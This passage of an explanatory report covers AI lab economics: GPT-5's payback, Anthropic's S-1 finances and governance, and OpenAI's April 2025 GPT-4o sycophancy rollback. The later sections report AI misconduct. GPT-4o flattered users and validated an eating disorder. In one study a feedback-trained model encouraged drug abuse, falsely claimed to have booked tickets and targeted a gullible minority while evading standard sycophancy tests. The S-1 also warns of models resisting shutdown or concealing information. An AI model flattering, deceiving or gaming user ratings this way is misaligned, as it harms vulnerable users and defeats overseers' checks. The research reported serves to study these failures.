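They estimated revenue from OpenAI's monthly income at the start and end of the period, about $1 billion in July and $1.7 billion in December, assuming steady growth in between. They assigned the bundle a share of the year's $8.8 billion inference bill in proportion to its revenue. They assumed that 40% of staff costs went to running products and 60% to research.

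After inference costs, the bundle made about $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%. Other running costs used up nearly all of that. To test these estimates, the researchers repeated the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain items. The gross margin was between 25% and 45% in 90% of the runs. After all costs except research, the margin was between −30% and 10%, with a median of −5%. These figures exclude the 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly had to pay Microsoft, which would have cost another $1.2 billion.

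Development cost is the hardest part to assign. The study counts OpenAI's research between the release of its previous major model, o3, in April 2025 and that of GPT-5 in August. That research cost about $5 billion, so even on the generous measure, gross profit, GPT-5 earned back only about 40 cents of each dollar spent on it. In Amodei's 2026 example, a model earns $3 for each dollar of training cost, after the cost of serving customers.

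The audited accounts, which leaked after the study appeared, support its conclusion. Their 43% gross margin would raise the bundle's gross profit to about $2.6 billion. But research spending for the year was higher than the study assumed, and applying the study's share to the actual total gives $6.7 billion. The two corrections nearly cancel, and GPT-5 earned back 39% of that research spending. The accounts also imply a full-year margin of −13% before research costs, well inside the study's range.

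The choice of which months to count matters far more than either correction. Much of the research before August 2025 also informed later models, while GPT-5 benefited from work on earlier reasoning models such as o1. If OpenAI's research spending was growing 2.3 times a year, as the study assumes, an equally long period a year earlier would have cost only about $2.3 billion, close to what GPT-5 earned. If models draw mainly on old research, then GPT-5 would have roughly paid for itself, but OpenAI would also have to wait longer for a return on its current research.

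Extending the period helps less. When the researchers included GPT-5.2 and its first three months of sales, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but development costs rose to more than $7 billion. They thought another three months might be enough to break even. OpenAI was making $700 million a month in gross profit by February 2026, and at that rate, closing a $3 billion gap would have taken a little over four months.

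GPT-5's contribution is hard to measure partly because customers subscribe to ChatGPT rather than to a particular model. Some would have stayed even if OpenAI had never released GPT-5, so the bundle's revenue overstates what the model added. Without GPT-5, others might have left for Gemini or Claude and never paid for GPT-5.2, and the bundle leaves out that later revenue. A better measure would be OpenAI's profits with GPT-5 minus its profits without it, but nobody can observe the second figure.

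Revenue has grown very quickly since GPT-5. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It notes that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share. A model that spends four months as OpenAI's flagship now brings in more than twice as much as GPT-5 did.

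It also costs more to develop. If research takes half of OpenAI's $50 billion computing spend this year, as it did in 2025, it will use $25 billion against expected revenue of about $35 billion. That is 71 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 63 cents in 2025. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think OpenAI's models have become easier to pay for.

### How long a model can be sold

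GPT-5 made about $500 million a month in gross profit. At that rate, it would have needed around ten months to recover $5 billion, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base version of GPT-5 within three months. In Amodei's example, each model has a full year of sales.

Open-weight models can shorten this period further. Their developers publish the model's files, so any company with enough chips can run it and sell access. Customers who are satisfied with a slightly older standard of performance can then choose among many suppliers, who compete mostly on price. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on a broad index of ability, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October, so a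 lab may be able to charge a premium for longer in some fields than in others.

Followers can also develop models more cheaply. If nine-tenths of a leading lab's research computing goes to finding out what works, a company that learns the answers from publications, rumours or the finished model can skip much of that work. It can even train on the leader's output. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do this. MiniMax used a larger share of its computing for final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect if it had copied. Z.ai did not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

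Prices fall quickly once others can match a model. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that sold for $10 per million tokens would face equally good competitors at about $4.80 after four months and $1.10 after a year. The lab's own serving costs fall too, which protects its percentage margin, but it earns less on each token and must sell far more of them to recover the same development cost.

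Amodei expects AI labs to make some profit despite competition. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared AI to cloud computing, where the cost of entry is so high that only three or four large companies compete and none has to sell at cost. He said models also differ more than cloud services do, since customers prefer Claude for some kinds of work and GPT or Gemini for others. Patel, the host, objected that there were already three leading labs and none was profitable. Amodei replied that the labs were earning good margins on their current models and spending the money on much larger successors.

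That answer depends on costs levelling off. Amodei thinks they must, because computing is growing about threefold a year and the economy cannot grow that fast. There is some evidence that a limit is close, since spending on AI equipment and buildings is already approaching $1 trillion a year and has less room to keep multiplying. Amodei also expects labs to restrain themselves, because each additional dollar spent on training brings a smaller improvement. In the example with $100 billion of computing, raising research's share from 50% to 70% costs another $20 billion and makes the training run only 1.4 times as large.

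If costs do rise more slowly, say by half each year, and *r* is 2, a lab would make a profit equal to half the cost of its last model. But *r* might fall at the same time. Customers pay a premium for a model because it is better than the cheap alternative, and open-weight models may catch up if the leaders improve more slowly. Amodei also allows for a worse outcome, in which models stop improving after a lab has paid for a very large training run, and the lab loses that money.

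### Why a lab cannot just stop training

A lab could avoid losses for a while by cancelling its next model. In Amodei's first example, the lab would have reported a $2 billion gain in 2025, before serving costs, instead of an $8 billion loss. It would have saved the training money immediately, and its customers would have had no reason to leave while it still offered the best model available.

The lab would run into trouble when rivals released a better model. Patel suggested that it would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins, and Amodei agreed that a lab that never trained another model would fall behind and lose its demand. In the example, the cancelled model would have earned $20 billion in 2026. The old model would have to compete with newer ones at falling prices. If its price fell to a ninth over the year and customers used it as much as before, its revenue would drop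 from $2 billion to about $220 million, and many customers would probably have left by then.

The result would be different if every lab stopped developing new models at the same time. You and Bye argue that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for some time if models stopped improving, because many people and companies have yet to adopt existing models. Leading labs would no longer face new models from rivals, though they would still have to compete with open-weight models as those caught up. No lab can make this happen alone, so each has to keep paying for the next model for as long as its rivals do.

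## Anthropic's prospectus: revenue that can leave, costs that cannot

OpenAI's accounts became public through leaks, but Anthropic published its own on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are audited, and those for 2026 are not. Anthropic amended the S-1 in November to add third-quarter results and a total for its computing contracts.

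Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay for what they use. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion of that half-year's revenue, or 80%, came from these business customers. Nearly all the rest came from subscriptions, since Anthropic has pledged to keep advertising out of Claude.

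### Sales, costs and cash

The quarterly figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and from Sacra's *Anthropic*. All are in billions of dollars except the ratio. Some first-quarter figures are the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
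| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The adjusted result leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable donations. On that measure, Anthropic made $1.62 billion in the first half of the year, 10% of revenue. Under standard accounting, it had an operating loss of $693 million, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

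The ratio in the table, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency, is revenue divided by the company's total spending on computing, for research as well as for customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025, which means Anthropic spent $1.45 on computing for every dollar of revenue. Two quarters later it spent 48 cents per dollar.

Part of that improvement came from a shortage of computing. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, and a company in that position sells nearly everything it can run. In the third quarter it rented $5.0 billion of extra capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and the ratio fell. If that capacity had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have had no operating loss for the quarter. The company also blames the loss on $2.0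 billion of non-cash charges from matching its employees' donations to charity.

According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

Serving customers seems to account for a small part of Anthropic's computing bill. Kahn puts the cost of the tokens it sold in the first half at $2.4 billion, which would mean a gross margin of 85%. The true margin is probably lower, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, and the platforms' cut may be included in the $3.17 billion it spent on sales, marketing and partnerships. Deducting all of that spending would reduce the margin to 66%. Before the filing, Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, estimated a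 margin of 44%. That estimate was lower still because it deducted all computing costs, including research.

Kahn also puts the cost of research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on all computing. Kahn's two figures add up to the company's spending on computing and staff, so the larger one probably includes researchers' pay. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the computing total suggests that research used about $6.5 billion of computing in six months, or 40 cents per dollar of revenue. For all of 2025, Epoch AI puts the cost of training at $4.1 billion, or 91 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's research spending has therefore grown quickly, but its revenue has grown faster, and by Amodei's arithmetic a lab can make a profit under that condition.

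Anthropic's operations also generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half and $6.6 billion over nine months. The first-half figure is partly due to when customers paid and when Anthropic paid its own bills. The company spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings in the first half. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly all of it investors' money. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a critical reading of the prospectus, that the company has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised.

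### Why the reported loss was $80 billion

Despite this, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, about five times its revenue. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. When the shares gain value, the note adds to the reported loss, as the rights held by OpenAI's investors did before OpenAI restructured.

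Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, so shares promised at the first valuation would be worth nearly 16 times as much at the second (ignoring dilution). Other non-cash charges on financial instruments added $8.7 billion to the first-half loss. Revaluation also caused most of the third-quarter net loss, accounting for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion.

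None of this money left the company, and Mowshowitz regards the notes as converted already in all but name.

### Short sales contracts and long purchase contracts

The serious risk in the prospectus is that Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers for longer than its customers have promised to pay it.

Most customers pay by the token. They can spend more without signing a new contract, and their contracts let them use less or leave with little or no notice. So far they have used far more. Customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times what they did then, while investors in ordinary software companies look for 1.2 times. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Sacra notes that companies often use Anthropic and OpenAI side by side and move work to whichever has the better model. Spellbook, which sells contract-review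 software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue committed under contract, less than two and a half months of sales at the third quarter's pace.

Anthropic's own obligations last much longer. It orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Its leases on chips supplied through Broadcom run for five years, and some power and data-centre contracts run for 20, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The 20-year contracts include "take-or-pay" terms, which require payment even if the service goes unused, and pass on fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic also owes its three main cloud providers minimum payments regardless of use, with $121.3 billion due to Google, $110 billion to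 Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays these only as the providers deliver the capacity.

If demand fell, Anthropic's revenue would drop within weeks, but it would still owe payments for years. Anthropic warns that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements too, so it could end up in default with suppliers it was still paying on time. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic, are also its investors, customers and competitors. Their stakes in Anthropic would give them some reason to be lenient, but they might also want to take back computing capacity for their own products.

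Renting everything at short notice would avoid the mismatch, but short-notice rentals proved expensive in the third quarter. A lab that orders too little also loses customers to rivals that can serve them.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

The original prospectus left the total blank. Readers who added up the contracts it described got different totals because they counted different agreements and some categories overlap.

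| Total | Given by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Future cloud purchases from Amazon, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and smaller suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | Contracts worth $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven large agreements for cloud services and leased equipment |
| $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
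| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | A rough total for all compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

Anthropic's own total is the best measure of the whole burden, but even that leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

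Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion. Some of the remainder may come from its agreements with SpaceX, now worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The first agreement, as Rolfes described it in June, required Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month and let either side leave on 90 days' notice. Leaving would still have cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion, mostly for moving its work elsewhere.

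The published payment schedule covers all $900.9 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to have incurred $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That leaves about $381 billion for October 2027 through December 2030, or $117 billion a year. The remaining $449 billion is spread over 2031 to 2045, averaging $30 billion a year.

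OpenAI is more exposed by this measure. Its agreements to buy computing were expected to cost about $750 billion by 2030, nearly 19 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 are less than seven times its own, but this overstates the difference because Anthropic counts cloud sales at full price and OpenAI does not.

### If revenue stays flat, halves or doubles

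At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in revenue a year. The $441 billion in spending it cannot cancel equals six and a half years of that revenue, and Anthropic has other costs as well.

The payment schedule lets us estimate when a shortfall would matter. Suppose Anthropic starts with $132 billion, pays every commitment on time, buys no more computing and raises no more money. Suppose also that its other cash costs stay at the third-quarter level, about $18 billion a year excluding share-based pay and donation matching.

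| Annual revenue | $441 billion in years of revenue | Cash result, first 12 months | Cash result per year, October 2027 to 2030 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (halved) | 13 | −$55 billion | −$101 billion | Mid-2028 |
| $68 billion (flat) | 6.5 | −$21 billion | −$68 billion | Spring 2029 |
| $136 billion (doubled) | 3.25 | +$47 billion | About zero | Not before 2031 |

Anthropic has therefore bought so much computing that its revenue must double for it to break even in the later years. If revenue stayed flat, its computing bills would still rise to almost three times what it pays now.

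The estimate is sensitive to how many contracts Anthropic could cancel. If it could cancel 30% of all its commitments, the share Tully found cancellable, and revenue stayed flat, it would reach the end of 2030 with about $27 billion left. If revenue halved, it would still run out of cash in early 2029. Delays to data centres would also help, because payments start only on delivery. The November share offering would raise about $59 billion before fees at the middle of the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would fund the company for about ten more months in the flat-revenue case.

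Recent growth makes the doubled case look easily achievable. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. Two more quarters of growth at the third quarter's rate would more than double its revenue, but Anthropic tells investors to expect slower growth over time.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times in ten. If it still plans that way, and doesn't count on new investment, it must think the chance of roughly doubling its revenue is about 90%. That is a confident forecast for a business whose customers can leave at short notice, though less reckless than it would seem from the $900.9 billion figure alone.

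### Longer sales contracts, leased chips and capped plans

To make its revenue last longer, Anthropic offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they cannot cancel. Contracted future revenue rose by $3 billion between June and September, to $13.8 billion, in a quarter when total revenue was $17 billion. The computing payments due over the following year are five times the contracted total, so these contracts do not yet provide much protection. Anthropic also earns less per token under them, and a customer in financial trouble may try to renegotiate its minimum, just as Anthropic might try to renegotiate its computing payments.

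Anthropic is replacing expensive short-term computing capacity through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Instead of renting finished cloud services, it leases chips and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies build and run for it. Tully reports that it will also buy some chips outright. Rent on one equipment lease will total about $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic secures the buildings first and commits to most of the chips later, so it may be able to order fewer if demand disappoints. Still, the programme lowers the cost of each unit of computing by making more of the total cost fixed.

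Suppliers carry part of the risk. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes one example of a backstop, which is a promise to cover payments if the customer cannot make them. The backstop helps Anthropic obtain chips that lenders might otherwise refuse to finance, but Broadcom would lose money if Anthropic failed.

The third response concerns subscriptions, which supplied 21% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic includes Claude Code, its programming agent, in flat-fee plans, and an agent can use as many tokens in an afternoon as ordinary chat uses in a month. If the agent read 2 million tokens and wrote 100,000 in one working session, the session would cost $10 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, which is $4 per million tokens in and $20 per million out. A developer who ran one session every working day would use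 about $210 of tokens a month on a $20 plan. Anthropic's own cost is well below list price, and stored text that the agent reads again is cheaper, but Anthropic would still risk heavy losses on a plan without a cap.

Allowances and paid credits limit those losses on individual plans, and Anthropic goes further with large organisations. The flat fee on its self-service enterprise plan, $20 a month per person, now covers only access, and Anthropic charges for all use at the normal token rates.

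Usage caps make most sense while computing is scarce, because Anthropic can sell the capacity that subscribers don't use to businesses that pay full price. In a slump, Anthropic would have to pay for its chips even if they sat idle, so using them to answer an extra message would add almost nothing to its costs. It and other labs with idle chips would then have good reason to raise allowances or cut prices to win customers, which could start a price war that reduced revenue further.

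### Who controls the company

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty allows directors to put safety before profit in a particular decision but does not require them to do so every time.

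Two special kinds of share keep control away from ordinary investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds shares that let it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither kind of share pays its holder anything. The public can buy shares with one vote each, while the big business partners mostly hold shares with no votes. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some rules on independent directors, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

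Anthropic also warns investors that its models may behave in unintended or misaligned ways, which could include resisting shutdown or concealing information, and that a catastrophe could cost more than insurers would cover. Stronger safeguards could restrict its products or delay their release. In November it added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for increasingly capable models. The threshold is met when AI dramatically speeds up progress, and reaching it would trigger further safety requirements.

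Anthropic estimates that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Its adjusted operating profit over the same period was about $4.2 billion. Removing all of those customers at once, with no fall in costs, would have wiped out 40% to 56% of that profit. The real cost of strict enforcement would be lower, because not every violation involves safety and some of the computing would have gone to other customers.

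Supporters of this structure can argue that it protects safety spending from shareholders, the people most likely to object to it. If the share price collapsed, shareholders could not outvote the founders or choose a majority of the board. Directors who delayed a profitable model could cite the company's public purpose, which investors would have known about when they bought their shares.

Mowshowitz is much less reassured. The founders can overrule the Trust if they join with the employees, who will receive a special class of voting shares, and the Trust seems to Mowshowitz to be set up for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. On this reading, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and its business plan depends on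 using AI to speed up its own research because it expects to lose to rivals otherwise.

Special shares can protect the board from shareholders, but not from suppliers with signed contracts. If revenue stayed flat, the payment schedule would leave the company about $68 billion a year short from late 2027, and the founders' votes would not reduce that shortfall. Dismissing safety researchers would save little, since all of Anthropic's staff together cost $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026. A board in that position would have stronger reasons to release models sooner, enforce its usage rules less strictly and accept conditions from whoever offered new money.

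## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval and flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The episode is a good case for examining whether subscription revenue makes a chatbot sycophantic, because consumer subscriptions supplied most of OpenAI's revenue at the time and the company published two accounts of what went wrong.

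OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The company continued retraining the model after launch and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year.

### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

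Late on Sunday, engineers tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also too flattering. Altman had said on X that "the last couple of" updates were at fault, but OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

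### How ratings turned into flattery

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, described the training in more detail.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers and trains it to produce more answers like those that score well. The score combines several reward signals, some of which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, while others measure whether users like it.

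The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to use it, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with changes to memory and training data, had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

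An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the scores are

candid: 0.8 − 0.3*w*
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once *w* is above one-third. If two teams each propose a change that gives user approval a weight of 20%, the candid answer still scores higher under either change alone, but the flattering one scores higher under both, because the combined weight is 40%. OpenAI describes something similar, in that each of its changes had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

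OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the new version liked it, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to do well in a test that counts them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

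OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also trained GPT-5 with a reward signal to discourage sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models.

### Return visits and the decision to launch

In its explanations, OpenAI mentions "usage patterns" only as one of several things an A/B test measures, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that they mattered a good deal. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, had started regularly measuring how often people used it, which some colleagues thought was irrelevant. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

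Engineers had built many candidates for the April update, and one called HH stood out in A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep the conversation going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI chose HH because of its performance figures.

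Four months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company didn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. The company did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it took this as a sign that the product was useful, and it hoped that people ChatGPT had helped would "subscribe for the long haul".

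This is close to what a flat-fee business should want, and return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness. But a person who returns for praise is counted the same as one who returns for good advice.

Most of OpenAI's users paid nothing, and the company had not yet introduced advertising, so their extra visits raised its costs without bringing in revenue. OpenAI still cared about daily use because free users might subscribe later and because investors were paying for growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also link daily use to fundraising, writing that OpenAI was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and the billions it needed from investors.

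Safety researchers at OpenAI had already studied heavy use with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, following 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025.

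By then the company knew of much more serious cases. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Nobody can say how many of these crises the flattery caused, because some of the people may already have been unwell. GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating and better at detecting distress.

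It was also less popular with some users. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In September it began switching sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

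Users who objected organised under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts after the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found equally varied complaints, including objections to how OpenAI managed the change. These posts show only the views of people who joined a protest, many of whom missed GPT-4o's creativity or dependability rather than its praise.

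By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users still used it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions of users a day. If the 0.1% referred to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it would mean 800,000 people.

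If they all paid $20 a month and all cancelled, OpenAI would lose between $24 million and $192 million a year, or 0.2% to 1.5% of its 2025 revenue. The number at risk was probably larger in August 2025, before OpenAI released warmer successors.

The protest had more influence than you would expect from these sums. OpenAI wrote that Plus and Pro subscribers who supported GPT-4o said they preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", and that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Both models let users choose a friendlier tone. Friendliness differs from sycophancy, but the two are hard to separate in training. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites evidence that making a model warmer can also make it more sycophantic.

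### Experiments on flattery and approval

Labs have a commercial reason to allow flattery only if it pleases people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how common flattery is and how it affects people. When giving advice, the 11 models they tested endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. For 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

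They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with either an approving or a disapproving version of GPT-4o. Those who chatted with the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who chatted with the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes and did not depend on whether the style was warm or neutral.

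Participants preferred the approving version. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier paper with the same title, which covered two of the three experiments, that people rated this version's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

The design probably exaggerates what a lab would lose by making its model more candid. In the live chats, the researchers told the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. An honest adviser would often find fault on both sides, and people might like that nearly as much as approval. The participants also said only that they would return, and the researchers did not measure whether they did or whether they would pay.

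Naveed and Fain (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions: to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic, or to behave as normal. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the model was accurate 82% of the time with the accuracy-first instructions, 60% with the normal ones and 9% with the strongly sycophantic ones.

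Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or used it to improve their emails. They found the candid version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the normal one, and the quality of their finished emails didn't differ significantly. Each version had only about 50 users in each study, so the studies could have missed small differences.

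On this evidence, a lab would do little to improve a current model's ratings by making it more flattering, and might lower them by making it more candid. This fits the public reaction to HH, which many users disliked once they noticed how much it praised them. It fits less well with the A/B test, in which people preferred HH and returned to it more often, so flattery may help a product until customers recognise it.

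Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this before the GPT-4o episode in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small, safety-trained Llama model from Meta and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug abuse and violence when a user seemed to want approval for them. In another test, it claimed to have booked tickets after the booking had failed, because users gave better ratings when they didn't know about the error.

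Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, gave them harmful advice and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no increase. The experiment shows why OpenAI could not rely on a small A/B test to reveal this kind of harm, but not how often real people reward bad advice, because the researchers designed the gullible users to do so. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That is too few to affect an average rating, but it amounts to 560,000 people.

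### Sycophancy in 2026

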